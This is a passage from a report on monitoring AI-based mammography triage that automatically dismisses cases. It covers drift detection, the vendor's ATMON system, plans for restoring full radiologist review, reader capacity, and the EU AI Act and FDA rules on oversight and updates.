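The researchers found an upward shift in scores, which is easier to notice than a downward one because too many recalls soon cause complaints. If scores had drifted downwards, the AI would have recalled fewer women, which might have looked like an improvement. The researchers' rule set only an upper limit on recalls. A service that uses AI to dismiss cases also needs a lower limit, because when scores fall, more women go home without anyone reading their mammograms.

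A service could catch many such shifts before they affect anyone. In the London study, the AI finished its analysis a median of 18 minutes after the mammogram, while women in Northern Ireland, for example, can wait up to two weeks for a result letter. If a service held each week's dismissals until someone had checked the charts, clinicians could read the mammograms from an abnormal week before the letters went out.

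### ATMON

Vara built a monitoring system called ATMON to support its certificate for autonomous triage. According to Vara, ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating threshold, and tracks scanner changes, system faults and daily performance. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. In a separate article, Vara says the system also monitors cancer detection and recall rates, and that the company has tracked every clinical case since its first in Germany in 2019.

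These are sensible signals, and returning to full reading is the right response. But neither of the company's accounts gives the limits, the expected delay before an alarm, the rate of false alarms, or the number of times a site has gone back to full reading. Without these details, a screening programme cannot work out how many women the AI might wrongly dismiss before ATMON reacts. The accounts also don't explain what happens to women whose mammograms the AI dismissed shortly before an alarm.

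Vara compares autonomous triage to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they should take back control. The comparison makes autonomous triage seem easier to supervise than it is. Pilots can see from their instruments that a plane is off course, but radiologists don't see the cases the AI dismisses, so they depend on ATMON to detect the problem.

Vara also has a financial interest in keeping sites on autonomous triage. The NHS study calls for independent monitoring, which would reduce this conflict. A programme could at least require Vara to disclose the limits and let an outside statistician test them on past data. The statistician could, for example, artificially lower the scores and count how many women the AI dismisses before the alarm goes off.

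### Restoring full review

A service should decide how it will restore review before it removes any. The plan below is an illustration for the example site.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Dismissed women to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner or its settings change | Radiologists read every mammogram from that machine | Those screened on it since the change |
| A CUSUM of scores or share dismissed crosses its limit | Radiologists read every mammogram at the site | Those dismissed since the sum was last at zero |
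| The audit finds more cancers than allowed | Radiologists read every mammogram at all sites that use the same AI version | Everyone that version dismissed since her last screen |
| First-year interval cancers exceed their limit | Radiologists read every mammogram while a panel reviews the earlier images | The groups in which the panel finds visible cancers |

The CUSUM trigger uses the last zero because that is the usual estimate of when the change began. In the five-week example, the service would go back to the start of week 3.

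#### Who decides

Stopping dismissal should be much easier than resuming it. The software should restore full reading automatically when a signal crosses its limit, and any senior reader should be able to restore it on suspicion alone. Only a group that includes the screening director, a medical physicist and an independent statistician should be able to resume dismissal. A manager under pressure to clear a backlog should not be able to override an alarm.

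Each party also has to report its own changes. Mackenzie and colleagues assign responsibility to AI suppliers, scanner manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services. This makes sense because each controls something that can affect the AI, but each may assume another has checked. One named person at each site should therefore keep a log of every change.

#### Women already dismissed

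Recalling every woman whose mammogram was dismissed would cause unnecessary anxiety and overwhelm the clinics. Radiologists can first read the stored mammograms and recall only women with suspicious findings. If an alarm sounds four weeks after a change, they have about 1,600 mammograms to read, which takes two readers a total of 36 hours. If the problem is discovered only through interval cancers two years after the change, they have 40,000 to read, which takes about 910 hours. By then some of the images are so old that a new mammogram would be more useful.

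The service can find the right women only if it has kept the AI's scores, thresholds and software versions. In the chest X-ray study, the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the records from the second hospital group. Luis and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how long to keep the data. A screening service should keep them at least until follow-up is complete.

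#### After a software update

A new version of the AI can be better on average but worse for some women. When Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms, 58 screen-detected cancers rose to the top score, but 11 dropped below it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least intermediate suspicion. The number of interval cancers with the top score only changed from 90 to 89, but 23 rose to that score and 24 dropped below it.

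A software update can also change what a score means. The older version gave the lowest score to 12.2% of mammograms and the newer one to 9.0%. After the update, a service that dismissed only mammograms with the lowest score would have dismissed about a quarter fewer, while one that dismissed scores 1 to 7 would have dismissed almost the same number.

Besides running the new version on stored mammograms, a service can use test sets from national quality schemes. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a comparison of two AI versions on such sets alongside human readers. These sets contain a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, so they can reveal a serious fault quickly, but a service cannot use them to estimate how many women a new version would dismiss.

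An update to the scanner is harder to test because there are no old images taken with the new settings. Radiologists have to read every mammogram from that machine until the service has enough new ones. Checking the share of mammograms the AI dismisses takes a few weeks, but repeating the first stage of the illustrative plan, with 15,500 low-risk cases, would take the example site more than nine months, even if all its machines had the same update. Most sites will have to pool results with others that use the same machine and settings.

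#### Enough readers

Restoring review also requires readers who are still qualified. Under double reading, the example site has 80,000 readings a year, enough for 16 people to meet England's minimum of 5,000 each. If the AI dismisses half the mammograms and two people read each of the rest, only eight can meet the minimum.

Those eight could take back the other 40,000 readings, which would add about 57 hours a year each, or just over an hour a week, plus any backlog. If the service had also moved to one reader for the remaining mammograms, it would have enough work for only four readers. Each would have to go from 5,000 readings a year to 20,000, and losing one to illness or resignation would be much more serious.

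A service could prepare for an AI failure by sharing readers with neighbouring services, but this works only if their AI systems don't fail at the same time. An update from one supplier could affect every site that uses its product. Readers also need regular practice without AI because they may otherwise lose skill.

### Legal duties

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI in many medical devices. People must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its results and stop it. The oversight should suit the system's risks and autonomy. Because the requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, The Next Web describes Vara as "early rather than compliant".

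Whether monitoring counts as oversight depends on what it lets people do. Vara claims that ATMON provides the "continuous human oversight" the Act will require. Monitoring clearly helps people notice abnormal behaviour and stop the system, but it is less clear how anyone could override an individual result when no one looks at the case before the woman receives her letter. An automatic return to full reading is also a software safeguard, not supervision by a person.

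The argument for treating monitoring as oversight would be stronger if a named clinician at each site received the charts, understood the limits and had the power to stop dismissals at any time. An audit sample would help too, because clinicians would regularly see and correct some of the AI's decisions. The argument would be much weaker if only the supplier could inspect the monitoring system.

#### The FDA's position

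In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has clearer rules for planned updates than for monitoring. A manufacturer's application can include a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the AI and how the company will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the company doesn't have to submit a new application for a change that follows the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

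According to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025), the FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to link each expected update to specific data, tests and monitoring, and stresses that they must make the changes exactly as planned.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, which covers monitoring after sale, was still a draft in April 2026. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, told MedTech Dive that the agency was reviewing comments on it. The final version, which like other FDA guidance would not be legally binding, is on the agency's "B-list", the second tier of priorities for planned guidance. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests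 Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

A change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to its AI. It would not alert the manufacturer when a hospital upgraded its mammography machines, the kind of change that tripled the AI's recalls in the UK programme. The hospital would still have to detect such changes itself.
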